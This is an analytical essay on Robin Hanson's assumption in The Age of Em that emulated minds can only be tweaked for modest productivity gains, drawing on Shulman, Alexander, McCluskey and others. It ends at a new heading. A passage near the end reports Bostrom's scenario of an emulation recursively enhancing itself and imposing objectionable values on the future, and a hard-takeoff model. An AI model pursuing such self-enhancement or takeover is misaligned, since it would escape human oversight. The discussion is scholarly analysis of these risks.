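# Robin Hanson's assumption that tweaking emulated minds brings only modest productivity gains

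## What does Hanson assume about changing emulated minds?

In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts an economy in which computer emulations of human brains, which he calls "ems", do almost all the work. He tries to predict their wages, cities, laws, friendships and religion, mostly by applying what economists and other scientists already know about people. That knowledge applies only if ems remain similar enough to people, which depends on how far their minds could be altered. Hanson assumes that the possible alterations are limited and would add only modestly to what an em can produce.

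An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then build a model that passes signals around in the same pattern. If the model is good enough, it responds to what it sees and hears much as the original person would. It has that person's memories, skills and habits, and an employer could persuade it to take a job. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) names three technologies that must be ready first: cheap enough computers, good enough scanners, and models of how brain cells behave. He leaves open which arrives last. He expects a broad transition that people see coming if computers are last, and a narrow one that surprises them if cell models are.

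That list does not include a theory of how the whole brain thinks. Hanson (1994) had already explained why in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay that uses the word "upload" for an em. Engineers would need to know how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, say, or a cluster of cells) changes state when it interacts with other units, and how the units connect in one actual brain. They would not need to understand the brain's larger organisation. He compared the job to porting software, because a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works. Ems might therefore come before anyone can write a human-level mind from scratch. For the same reason, Hanson thinks their makers would not know how to improve them much.

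Hanson separately assumed that conventional AI, which engineers program or train rather than copy from a brain, would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive. Progress since 2016 has made that much harder to believe, but the question of how far one could alter an em doesn't depend on it.

### Copying and wages

Once one em exists, a second costs only the hardware to run it, and the copy is already trained. Hanson's 1994 essay gives the example of a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether there should be more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, who would have to start without her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which in practice means that its wages and any starting money would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she may agree even if the copy has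 to borrow money to buy its own brain and body.

The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so the copying continues until pay for contract lawyers has dropped to about her minimum. This happens even if only a few lawyers agree to copy themselves, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. A large fraction of the profession then consists of copies of whichever of them will work for least.

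Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes a company with a thousand vacancies for programmers that finds one very good, very hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times. The cost of computing keeps wages from falling to zero. An em in a virtual world needs no food, but someone has to rent its hardware and pay for energy and cooling. That cost is roughly proportional to the em's speed, so an hour of subjective time (time as the em experiences it) costs about the same at any speed.

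### A baseline built from assumptions

Hanson presents all this as a self-consistent scenario rather than a straightforward prediction. In passages that Anders Sandberg quotes in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson says he sets some defining assumptions, collects plausible arguments about what should go along with them, and combines the results. He picks the most likely option if one clearly stands out, but when several look about equally likely, he tends to pick whichever is easiest to analyse. For instance, he usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated.

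Hanson puts the chance that events will match his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. But he expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures where the key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of futures overall. If we treat these minimums as exact figures and suppose that the analysis is useless wherever the assumptions fail, they imply that he gave the assumptions about a one in three chance of holding.

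Hanson lists the limit on altering minds in his "Assumptions" chapter, beside the claims that engineers can emulate brains and can copy ems and run them at different speeds. A reader who rejects this limit is describing a different scenario, not finding an error in how Hanson derives his conclusions. The next question is how different that scenario would be. Sandberg suggests asking a similar question about the whole book, namely which small changes to the assumptions would radically change the outcome.

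The assumption is also convenient, because without it much of the social science Hanson uses might not apply to ems. That doesn't make it false, but he admits to preferring tractable options when the odds are close, so readers can't infer from its place in the baseline how probable he thinks it is.

### The wording and the numbers

Hanson writes that because complex brains remain poorly understood, ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set ..." He ends the chapter's section on complexity by saying more plainly that "any em can be tweaked in a limited number of ways." An online index of books includes this second quotation under the heading *brain emulation*.

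A tweak is a small change that leaves the overall organisation of the em's mind as it was, while a redesign changes the mind so much that it is no longer a near-copy of a human one. Hanson claims that engineers would not know how to rearrange an em's connections "usefully", meaning so that the em works better, though they could scramble them at random.

Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality with a tweak that has effects like castration, perhaps one they could consciously switch on and off. They might also enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, although he treats larger changes in brain size as a variation on his main scenario. He thinks ems are more likely to have weaker inclinations (for art, sex or parenting) than to lose any big human capacity completely. Alexander compares many of these tweaks to psychiatric drugs, except that an em has no body to suffer side effects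 and the engineer can confine the change to one small region of the brain. He also compares the engineer to someone who knows no HTML but manages, with enough prodding, to change the background colour of a web page.

Hanson's main number involving tweaks is in the chapter on labour. He expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities, once 1,000 scanned people have ems competing for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks are available. The tweaks seem to serve as a source of competition. If only one person's copies had a valuable tweak, they could charge extra for it. But a thousand people and a thousand tweaks give a million possible pairings, so any em probably has a rival that is nearly as good.

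Peter McCluskey asked in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* whether Hanson meant that this would leave a typical em 50% or 1% above bare subsistence. A commenter, evidently Hanson, guessed 10% in a reply beneath the review.

The wage result is not evidence that the gains from tweaks are small, because wages would end up in the same place whether the thousand tweaks were worth very little or a great deal. If a single tweak made every em in some trade twice as productive, copying would still continue until pay was back near the cost of hardware, and customers would get the gain through lower prices.

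A thousand is also a surprisingly large number for a "limited set". If each tweak added 1% to productivity and the gains multiplied, a thousand of them would make an em about 21,000 times as productive. If all thousand together only doubled its output, the average tweak would add just 0.07% or so. So for the total to stay modest, most tweaks must have tiny effects, suit only a few jobs, or fail to add up when combined. The last possibility is plausible for tweaks that work like drugs, since adding a second stimulant rarely helps as much as the first did.

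McCluskey puts a figure on the total, taking Hanson to allow moderate enhancements fairly quickly, "at most doubling IQ", before returns diminish. Hanson's own summary of the book gives no such ceiling. IQ is also an odd unit for one. Psychologists fix the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so doubling an average score gives 200, more than six standard deviations above the mean. No test can measure a score that high reliably, and nobody knows how it would convert into output per hour. It would also stretch the idea that ems stay within or near the human range. "Moderate" seems to mean moderate in its effect on the scenario, since McCluskey remarks that even trillions of dollars' worth of benefits from higher IQs would not much change Hanson's analysis.

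According to the abstract of Hanson's chapter *Variations*, after an initial burst of exploration the range of feasible tweaks grows slowly "but perhaps does not add much value". Over the same period the cost of computing falls exponentially and the economy grows exponentially, so tweaks are a minor part of the growth he foresees. New tweaks do have some effect on who gets the work, because they are one of the things that slowly make the top few clans more dominant. A clan is all the copies of one original person.

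### Three claims, and the period they cover

Hanson claims that useful tweaks exist, that all of them combined add only modestly to output, and that redesign comes late, but he supports some of these claims better than others. He is plainly confident that useful tweaks exist, since he counts on a thousand of them. He argues that redesign comes late because brains are complex, and in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) compares them to decades-old software whose source code nobody has. The claim that the total gain is modest has the least support, since it rests on the words "limited" and "usefully" and on a sentence containing "perhaps".

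They can also fail separately. If tweaks stacked, output could rise enormously while every em kept a recognisably human layout. If someone worked out how to rebuild human memory, the poor yield of ordinary tweaks would no longer matter. And a tweak can change an em a good deal yet be worth little to an employer, as suppressing sexuality might.

All of this concerns the early em era, which Hanson expects to last a year or two by the calendar. He thinks the human brain falls far short of the physical limits on the efficient use of atoms, energy and volume. Over millions or billions of years, he expects minds as capable as ours to run on far less matter and energy, or far more capable ones to run on the same amount. He also says he is not claiming that very distant descendants will have human-like psychologies. He would therefore agree with a critic who says that minds could be improved a great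 deal, but he denies that anyone in the early em era will know how to do it.

The 1994 essay makes the same core assumption but leaves less room for tweaks. Hanson argued there that a limited understanding of the brain would leave people much the same inside, however many devices they added on the outside. He did allow for "crude modification techniques", such as the equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture, which experimenters could try repeatedly from an identical starting point. But he discussed these as ways to change what uploads value, not to make them better at their jobs. He also suspected that nobody would need them, because people already vary so much that investors could look for candidates with suitable values and copy those. By 2016 he was allowing for a thousand useful tweaks. His emphasis on parenthood had also changed. In 1994 he thought the desire for children might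 be the hardest value to change in an upload, while in the book a weaker inclination towards parenting is one of his examples of a likely change.

The 2018 revised edition has four new sections and 18% more text. Hanson's website for this edition summarises the book chapter by chapter. The assumption appears there only as the "limited set of tweaks", with no sign that he revised it.

The older essay is more explicit about what would end the upload era. Hanson wrote that it would be over once human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost, or once people understood the brain's high-level organisation well enough to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off partial minds. If substantial modification ends the era, then by definition ems are not substantially modified during it. Hanson could still be wrong about how much time passes, and how much happens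 in the em economy, before such modification becomes possible.

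## Why would modest gains keep ems human-like, and for how long?

Firms in Hanson's scenario compete fiercely, so if one could profit by redesigning its workers, the rest would have to follow. If redesign isn't profitable, they have to compete by choosing which people to copy, how to train them and how fast to run them. None of these choices takes an em far outside the existing range of human minds. The workforce ends up full of unusual personalities, but they all come from real people, so Hanson can apply research on people to ems. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that the book tacitly assumes ems are as human as we are, but for behaviour at work, the reasoning above is Hanson's argument for that assumption.

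Ems stay human-like because the available tweaks don't change how the mind is organised. The small size of the gains matters less, since a firm with thin margins would adopt a tweak worth even 2%, and so would its rivals. Small gains do make the choice of whom to emulate more important, because even the best engineer can't turn a mediocre worker into a great one.

### Selection in place of modification

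Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive people, or about one in eight million of those alive today. If productivity followed a bell curve, all of them would be more than five standard deviations above the average. Selecting them would also raise any trait correlated with productivity. Even at a correlation of 0.2, the trait would average about one standard deviation higher in this group, so a typical em would have more of it than roughly 85% of people do. Real distributions are messier, and many of the best candidates might refuse to be scanned, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much employers could change the population without editing anyone.

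The traits Hanson lists fit this picture. He expects ems to be smart, gritty, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and not neurotic. He also expects them to tend to be married, religious and early risers, because he thinks such people are more productive. He compares ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and thinks they might work 12 hours per subjective day.

Other items on his list have causes besides selection. Most ems have lived 50 or more subjective years, so they are calmer and more trusting, like older people. Low wages push them towards the values of subsistence farmers, who cared more about honour, hierarchy and religion than rich people do now. They are beautiful because good looks cost almost nothing in virtual reality. A weaker interest in sex is one of the few items that might need a tweak.

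Training gives firms even more minds to choose from. A firm can train many copies of one person in different ways, then copy whichever turns out best. Hanson therefore expects employers to want trainees whose results vary a lot, but workers whose results vary little.

Hanson's last step, applying findings about people to ems, is the least secure. Psychologists mostly study ordinary people, none of whom has a million copies or a century of work experience. A pattern that holds among office workers today might fail among ems even if no one had tweaked their minds.

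### What depends on human-like minds

Many of the book's conclusions would hold even if em minds were redesigned. Wages would still fall towards the cost of hardware if firms could copy workers cheaply. Em cities would still need enormous cooling systems, and the economy would still grow quickly if factories could make workers as fast as other equipment.

The social predictions depend much more on ems staying human-like. Hanson says ems retire after a few subjective centuries because brains grow inflexible with experience, but redesigning the brain might fix that. He expects clans to borrow money, bargain over wages and accept legal liability as units, since copies of one person trust each other more than relatives do. That trust might not last if engineers could change one copy's motives without changing the others'. His predictions about romance, religion, swearing at work, team loyalty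 and the stories ems enjoy also draw directly on human psychology.

Some of these predictions could hold longer than others. Hanson expects the most entrenched features of human minds to last longest, including those that support social interaction and those we share with most mammals. If he is right, redesign might change how ems remember or calculate long before it changes how they make friends.

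### How long is a year or two?

The typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences about 83 years in a calendar month and 2,000 years in two calendar years. Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, which fits a century-long career into roughly one doubling. Our economy doubles about every 15 years, or three times in a 45-year career. A typical em would therefore find its world more stable than we find ours, even though that world changes very quickly by the calendar.

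Hanson estimates the length of the em era partly from history. By his estimates, the economy doubled between seven and ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. If the em economy doubles every month, ten doublings would take less than a year. He admits that a pattern drawn from three cases is weak evidence.

The arithmetic also creates a problem for Hanson, because em neuroscientists would have the same 2,000 subjective years to work out how to redesign a brain. If progress depended only on how long clever people had thought about a problem, the em era might end almost as soon as it began.

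### Researchers and doublings

In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers the closely related objection that conventional AI would reach human level within hours of the first ems, so there would be no em era worth studying.

Hanson measures progress in doublings of the economy instead of years of research. At past rates, he says, a typical subfield of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. Three centuries is about 20 doublings at today's rate, so if ems arrive halfway through, 10 doublings remain. Ems might speed up AI research relative to other innovation, because researchers could inspect and experiment with emulated brains. He doubts that this effect would be as large as a factor of two, but if it were, 5 doublings would remain. But much of the em economy's growth could come from making more ems. If half of it did, the same amount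 of innovation would take twice as many doublings, and the original 10 would become 20.

| Case | Doublings left | Calendar time, at one a month | Subjective time, at 1,000 times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ems arrive halfway | 10 | 10 months | about 830 years |
| Ems also double the relative pace of AI research | 5 | 5 months | about 420 years |
| Instead, half of growth comes from making more ems | 20 | 20 months | about 1,670 years |

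Hanson's opponents imagine a million ems, each a hundred times as good as an average AI researcher and running at a million times human speed. They suppose the field has had about a thousand researchers, so the ems would work a hundred billion times as fast and finish three centuries of research in a tenth of a second.

He replies that a million ems at that speed would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could pay for them. The same approach would also speed up most other kinds of innovation, so AI would not advance much faster than the rest of the economy. He doubts that copies of star researchers would be a hundred times as good as average, because big discoveries depend partly on luck. He also says that most useful innovation happens outside formal research. Countries that spend more on research don't clearly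 grow faster, though they should if adding researchers brought proportional gains.

Hanson says that, where people have measured it, the rate of progress seems to grow roughly as the square root of the number of researchers. Four times as many researchers would then make progress only twice as fast.

The square root alone wouldn't keep the em era from ending quickly. A hundred-billion-fold increase would still speed up research about 316,000 times, so three centuries of work would take about eight hours. That project would cost too much at first, but a smaller one would be affordable. If the em economy starts with the labour of ten billion people and puts 1% of it into AI research, it will have 100 million researchers instead of a thousand, and progress will be about 316 times as fast. The 150 years of work that remain when ems arrive would then take just under six months, or less if the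 research staff grew with the economy. To get back to 10 doublings, Hanson needs his broader claims that formal research contributes little and that one field can't get far ahead of the others.

Some economists expect research to respond much more strongly. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports that Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, warns that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years. For that to happen, either returns to extra research must hold up better than Hanson thinks, or the number of automated researchers must grow fast enough to make up for falling returns.

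### How much carries over to redesign?

*Researcher Returns Diminish* is about conventional AI and does not estimate how long ems would take to learn to redesign themselves. But Hanson's points about cost and diminishing returns apply to any research field, so they give some reason to doubt that a crowd of fast em neuroscientists would succeed within days.

Hanson's count of doublings comes from the past pace of AI research, so it doesn't apply to redesigning minds. Nobody has a comparable record for that, because nobody has been able to copy a human brain, change one part and run both versions. His limit of a factor of two is also less convincing when applied to redesigning ems. Looking inside emulated brains might help only modestly with writing AI software, but it is most of the work of redesigning an em. The experiments would also be quick, since an em running at 1,000 times human speed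 could grow from infancy to the age of 20 in about a week, letting researchers raise a redesigned mind and see how it turned out.

Redesign could also end the era by itself. Even if human-level conventional AI were 20 doublings away, redesign could come after three. To rule that out, Hanson needs a reason to think brains are unusually hard to improve, and the reason he gives is their complexity.

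### Conventional AI arrived early

Hanson starts his count by assuming that ems arrive when conventional AI is less than halfway to human level. He needs an assumption like this because employers would have little use for ems if ordinary software did the same work for less. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that simulated brains would probably "arrive late to the party", face tough competition and matter little to the economy.

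That objection looks much stronger in late 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most discussion of human-level AI now concerns dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, not dates two to four centuries away. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Jason Furman, a former head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks about ten people with AI could do most of what its staff of 35 did in his time. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. AI still can't do some jobs, but it is no longer believable to describe its progress as "less than halfway".

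Emulation has moved more slowly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that researchers might faithfully emulate brains of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within the decade. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The company Eon Systems recently connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, but Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that the simulated fly only flaps its wings on the ground. Hanson advises the company and reposted a comment from a critic of its claims.

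Experts had changed their expectations by early 2025, when Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 of them about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 50% chance that the first such system would come from machine learning and a 15% chance that it would be a brain simulation. One participant suggested that emulations could come before human-level AI only if governments coordinated to halt its development. The 15% probably overstates the chance that emulations will come first in the way Hanson assumes, because a participant might expect AI to take over most work without being conscious and still expect the first conscious computer to be an emulation. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously.

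In a later Overcoming Bias post, Hanson defends the scenario by arguing that computers gain on people partly because human minds are stuck in biological hardware. Emulation would remove that handicap, so ems might win back many of the jobs people had lost. He thinks the book would stay relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. He quotes the book's estimate of at least a 5% chance that its analysis would be a useful guide, and raises it to 80%.

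He based that confidence on two further expectations: that no single team would suddenly invent software able to do nearly everything, and that brains would long remain better than artificial software at tasks that require integration and abstraction. The second expectation is now hard to maintain, since proving theorems and analysing economic policy both require integration and abstraction. Sharing hardware would not help ems much if conventional AI needed less of it to do the same job.

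Hanson was already less sure by the time of the text generator GPT-3. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he called emulation only "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. He still takes the possibility of ems seriously, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, lists a recording of a 2026 talk by him under the book's title.

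If conventional AI takes most jobs before the first em exists, the em era may never happen. Hanson's book would then be a poor forecast, but that would not be evidence about how much a tweak could add to an em's output. But an AI system good enough at neuroscience to help build the first em might also work out how to reorganise one, and then Hanson could no longer assume that ems arrive while brains remain poorly understood.

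## Is a copied brain really so hard to improve?

An engineer running an em could change any bit of the file that stores it. Hanson argues that this power is worth little to someone who doesn't know which changes would help. He compares the brain to an old program that survives only as object code (the instructions a machine executes), without the readable source code that its programmers wrote.

In a June 2016 exchange on a futurist mailing list, Hanson argued to Rafal Smigrodzki, a critic of the book, that building a generic human mind from a collection of scanned brains would be like building one generic financial system from dozens of decades-old programs that do similar jobs and are available only as object code. He thinks both would be very hard, because you would have to work out which features matter and which are accidents of how each program was written or each brain developed.

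He also thinks software rots as people revise it, because each fix adds dependencies that make the next fix harder, until it is easier to start again. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) contrasts this with the usual meaning of "bit rot", where a program that nobody maintains stops working because the systems around it have changed. Regular updates help prevent that kind of failure, but if Hanson is right, they also make the software harder to change. Backups would let an em engineer undo a failed change, but they wouldn't remove the dependencies that successful changes leave behind.

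In an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) made the assumption even stricter. He treated an early em as a "big opaque black box" that an employer can use or not use, and assumed that nobody could merge two copies that had diverged or remove the part that does music. He said he did this to simplify the analysis and that other things might be possible in later eras, so the black box was partly a modelling choice.

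### Smigrodzki's objections

Smigrodzki thought the analogy was weak. He said existing programs use many different languages and structures, while ems would differ only slightly from one another. He also said that brains are modular and that object code isn't obviously modular. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical software, or whether all their parts use the same "language".

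Smigrodzki next argued that brains organise themselves. Programmers wrote the old financial code line by line, but a brain grows from a few basic principles acting on generic hardware and local data. The principles take up far less space than the memories and connections they produce, so an engineer who learned them could build a generic mind without deciphering any particular one. Rough numbers support him on size. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the brain's synapses, at about 100 trillion, would fill more than 12,000 gigabytes at one bit each.

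Hanson replied that statistical software also learns from data, and that decades-old object code for it would be just as hard to decipher. He added that the principles might need a lot of implementation detail to work. Being compact isn't enough to make something understandable, since biologists can read the whole genome and still can't say how it produces a mind.

Smigrodzki also pointed out that brains are documented by whole sciences, which must have advanced a great deal by the time anyone can make an em. Hanson doesn't directly answer this in his message. He could say that making an em takes good models of cells, so knowledge of cells might advance faster than theories of how brain regions work together. But that gap would be unlikely to last once researchers had working brains to study, with a record of what every cell was doing.

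Smigrodzki's last example was the brain-machine interface. With a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software, researchers can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. If such crude equipment can divide the brain into useful parts, he argued, engineers with access to every cell should be able to keep an em's important memories and discard the clutter. Hanson replied that this was one datum, and that the idea of brains being vastly easier to modify than software sounded like "wishful thinking". The interface shows that engineers can use a brain's output without understanding the whole brain, but rearranging what produces that output is much harder.

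Hanson spends much of the exchange pointing out what Smigrodzki doesn't know. That is fair, but the same ignorance limits Hanson. If nobody knows how modular brains are, nobody can be sure that redesigning them would take longer than the em era lasts. The two men were also arguing about generic and rejuvenated brains, which are redesigns rather than tweaks. Tweaks could bring large gains even if redesign is very hard, just as old software can be nearly impossible to restructure and still have a few settings that make it run much better.

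### Tangled, but well organised

Hanson gives a fuller argument in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a later blog post. Human programmers can open a blank file and add new code whenever they like, but brains take up precious space and use a lot of energy, so evolution had to keep improving how existing code was organised. He concludes that brains are better integrated than artificial software but less modular, with dense connections throughout. A change in one place is therefore likely to force changes in many others.

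This is a better argument than the one about old software, but parts of it support his critics' case. Hanson says that well-abstracted systems, in which one general mechanism does many jobs, benefit more from any effort to modify them. An improvement to such a mechanism in the brain could help with almost everything an em does, though a mistake would spread just as widely. He also sees little sign of rot in the evolved systems that people use to learn. And ems would escape the limits on space and energy that he thinks shaped the brain, so they might gain from changes that those limits ruled out.

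### Who would pay for a 10% saving?

One of Hanson's readers argued that competition would overcome these difficulties. Suppose researchers find a tweak that lets an em do the same work with 10% less processing. If they license it for 5% of wages, employers still save money, and the researchers collect 5% of an entire industry's wages until someone finds a better tweak. They need to find it only once, because every later copy includes it. Seven independent 10% savings would more than halve the cost of running an em.

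Other readers replied that the money might earn more elsewhere, and that firms tend to underinvest in research when competitors can copy the results. Carl Shulman explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) how this could happen with ems. If an improved em copies itself without limit, it drives wages down to subsistence and keeps little of the value it creates, so whoever paid for the research gets little back. Patents might help, but the incentive to pirate ems would be exceptionally strong, since em labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today. Shulman expects teams of copies with shared values to solve the problem by limiting their own numbers.

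In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman's paper, Hanson says that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply achieve most of the gains Shulman hopes to get from shared values. If he is right, people who invent tweaks could also be paid for them, which removes one of the better reasons to think firms would neglect tweaks.

Firms would probably look hard for tweaks to emulated minds, but they might not find good ones. Drug companies have an enormous incentive to cure Alzheimer's disease and have not found a cure.

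Engineers could also make ems far cheaper without changing how they think. In a passage that Shulman quotes in his 2008 guest post on Hanson's blog, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Hanson expects engineers to cut corners in the emulation software and easily find "several orders of magnitude" of efficiency gains before further gains become scarce. Much of this improvement would come before the em era, since firms wouldn't sell ems until they cost less than human workers.

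### Copies as test subjects

Scott Alexander thinks ems would speed up brain science. It is hard to experiment on a living person's brain without killing them, and governments object to such experiments. With ems, researchers could run randomised controlled trials on thousands of copies of one person and, if any died, reload them from a saved version.

Shulman describes a similar programme, in which experimenters alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive. The experimenters would also vary teaching methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Some discoveries would work only on the person they were tested on.

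Tweaks could be tested quickly, even if their effects are small. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tweak raises output by 0.1%, and that output normally varies by about 10% from one hour-long trial to the next. A standard statistical test would need roughly 157,000 trials with the tweak and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. That is about 36 years of em time, which a thousand copies running at 1,000 times human speed would finish in 19 minutes.

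If only one candidate in 10,000 works, finding each success takes about 360,000 years of em time. A tweak that suits a billion ems would save a million years of work per subjective year, and would make up for the search time in about four months. One that suits only a million ems would take 360 years. Shulman's point about individual quirks therefore matters a great deal, because Hanson's assumption is much safer if most tweaks work only for one clan in one job.

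Slow side effects are harder to test for, because running an em through a 50-year career takes 18 days even at 1,000 times human speed, and by then the economy is more than halfway to its next doubling. But employers might not care much about them. A tweak that would ruin a mind within a month could still be profitable in a copy that lasts an afternoon, and Hanson expects most em work to be done by "spurs", copies that end or retire within a workday.

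Hanson's best reply is that improvements have hidden drawbacks. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he notes that genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting people to work in loyal teams, so making ems even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. The same goes for other traits that evolution has long been tuning. But evolution didn't select for skill at contract law, and an employer might accept a tradeoff that would have been fatal to a forager.

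### Searching without understanding

The brain evolved without anyone understanding it, so engineers might improve a copy by trying random changes and keeping whatever works. According to a forum commenter who had read Hanson's book, he argues in it that brains are easily damaged by random changes and that we know too little to choose better ones. The commenter disagreed, citing people who function well after surgeons have removed half their brain and evidence that electrical stimulation can improve some narrow skills.

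The commenter had also talked to Hanson, who "didn't actually seem very confident" that evolutionary methods would fail to raise ems' intelligence significantly. But Hanson thought such gains would not dramatically affect em society. This account is second-hand, so it deserves limited weight.

The fact that people can survive losing half their brain doesn't show that random changes often make brains better. Redundancy would help a blind search, because experimenters could try many changes without wrecking the subject, but it would also hide some of the effects they were looking for.

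Engineers have a more efficient way to improve networks they don't understand. To train an artificial neural network, they calculate whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would improve its score, then adjust all the connections together. It's unclear whether this would work on an em, because engineers design artificial networks to make the calculation easy, while brain cells send abrupt pulses and respond to many chemicals. Someone would also need a way to score legal work. If the method did work, engineers could improve ems without first having a theory of the brain.

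Flies could provide the first real evidence. The 2025 report on brain emulation suggests that researchers might faithfully emulate a fly's brain within the decade. If they succeed, they could alter thousands of copies and count how many got better at tracking a smell. A faithful emulation would require more than a wiring diagram. Biologists published one for a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later modellers were still struggling to reproduce the worm's behaviour.

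### How a thousand tweaks add up

Hanson's thousand useful tweaks raise output only modestly if most of them are tiny or don't combine. The table illustrates how much each condition matters, assuming that gains multiply.

| Gain from each tweak | Number that work together | Output compared with an untweaked em |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 21,000 times |
| 1% | 100 | 2.7 times |
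| 1% | 10 | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 10 | 2.6 times |

When gains are small, the total depends almost entirely on the size of each gain times the number of tweaks that work together. Some tweaks might even work against each other. For example, a tweak for patience could cancel one for speed.

Hanson's argument from complexity gives some reason to expect such conflicts, because one change to a densely connected brain often interferes with another. But it doesn't establish how many tweaks would work together, and the total gain depends heavily on that number. If a hundred 1% tweaks work together instead of ten, the gain rises from about 10% to about 170%.

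### From better ems to an intelligence explosion

Large gains could also compound. Shulman reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described an emulation that learns to enhance its own intelligence, uses the result to enhance it further, and then imposes objectionable values on the future. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists brain emulation among several routes to an intellect far better than ours in virtually every domain.

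Shulman sets out the mechanism in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. Once an em engineer costs less than a human one, the project that made it can staff its own research with copies. Let *s* be the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

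Better designs raise *e*, so the same machines run more researchers, who find better designs faster. The pace of growth depends on how strongly *e* responds to *s*, which Shulman leaves open. If *e* rises with the square root of *s*, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, efficiency doubles at a steady pace. If *e* rises with the square of *s*, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and growth accelerates until it reaches some physical limit.

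Shulman thinks a government could cause an explosion by giving the project a large share of the country's server farms. In these three examples, ten times the hardware makes every doubling ten times quicker, but the first case still slows down. A government could get a large burst of progress that way without setting off an explosion.

The total gain available from tweaks matters too. The feedback runs out after about one and a half doublings if tweaks can raise output only by a factor of 2.7, but it could continue for more than fourteen if they can raise it by a factor of 21,000. Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that AI would explode in one small place and take over the world. The main question is again the returns to research, and in the passage that Shulman quotes, Hanson expects most efficiency gains to come from many small improvements, with only a few key insights that bring large ones.

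### Apes and spare parts

McCluskey suggests that tweaking emulated bonobos could produce superhuman minds. He thinks this would require only small changes to Hanson's assumptions about how tweakable human-like brains are. Humans and bonobos share a fairly recent ancestor and have very similar genes. A modest set of changes therefore evidently turned an ape's brain into ours, and a few more might improve it further.

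But those modest changes were to genes, which act on a brain as it grows. An engineer with a scan of an adult bonobo's brain has the finished wiring, and would have to alter a huge number of connections or learn to grow a new brain from edited instructions. Either looks more like a redesign than a tweak. If it worked, employers might not need human minds at all. McCluskey says this scenario is probably harder to analyse than Hanson's, and suggests understanding Hanson's first.

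Another forum commenter argued that if ems were easy to alter, they would lose their jobs. Employers want particular abilities, and they could get more of them by altering an em considerably. Enough alteration would turn the em into a purpose-built component that borrows some of the brain's methods. If ems were malleable enough, firms would buy these components, and there would be no economy of whole emulated people. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, also says that brain emulation is "not a stable resting point".

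Hanson answers in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* that a brain can't be divided into small units that work on their own, and that people use the whole of it for the general-purpose work that employers value most. But elsewhere on his blog he has suggested that human brains have a lot of spare capacity for any one job, and that we could probably gain a lot by discarding the modules an em doesn't need for its task. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with treating the brain as a black box. An engineer might find those modules by switching off a different region in each copy and checking whether the work got worse, without knowing how the remaining parts do the job.

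## Could small changes make ems inhuman anyway?

A tweak can add very little to an em's output and still remove much of what makes its mind human. Suppose a tweak made ems 2% more productive but unable to fall in love. Total output would barely change, but Hanson's predictions about romance would be wrong. Competition would still push firms to adopt the tweak. An employer that relies on day-long copies could switch quickly by making the next day's copies from the tweaked version.

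Even if tweaks bring only modest gains, Hanson still needs a reason to think the profitable ones would leave ems human-like. Scott Alexander doubts they would. In his 2016 review, he grants that engineers might manage only a few minor hacks, but argues that a few would be enough to make ems inhuman.

### Desire, attention and reward

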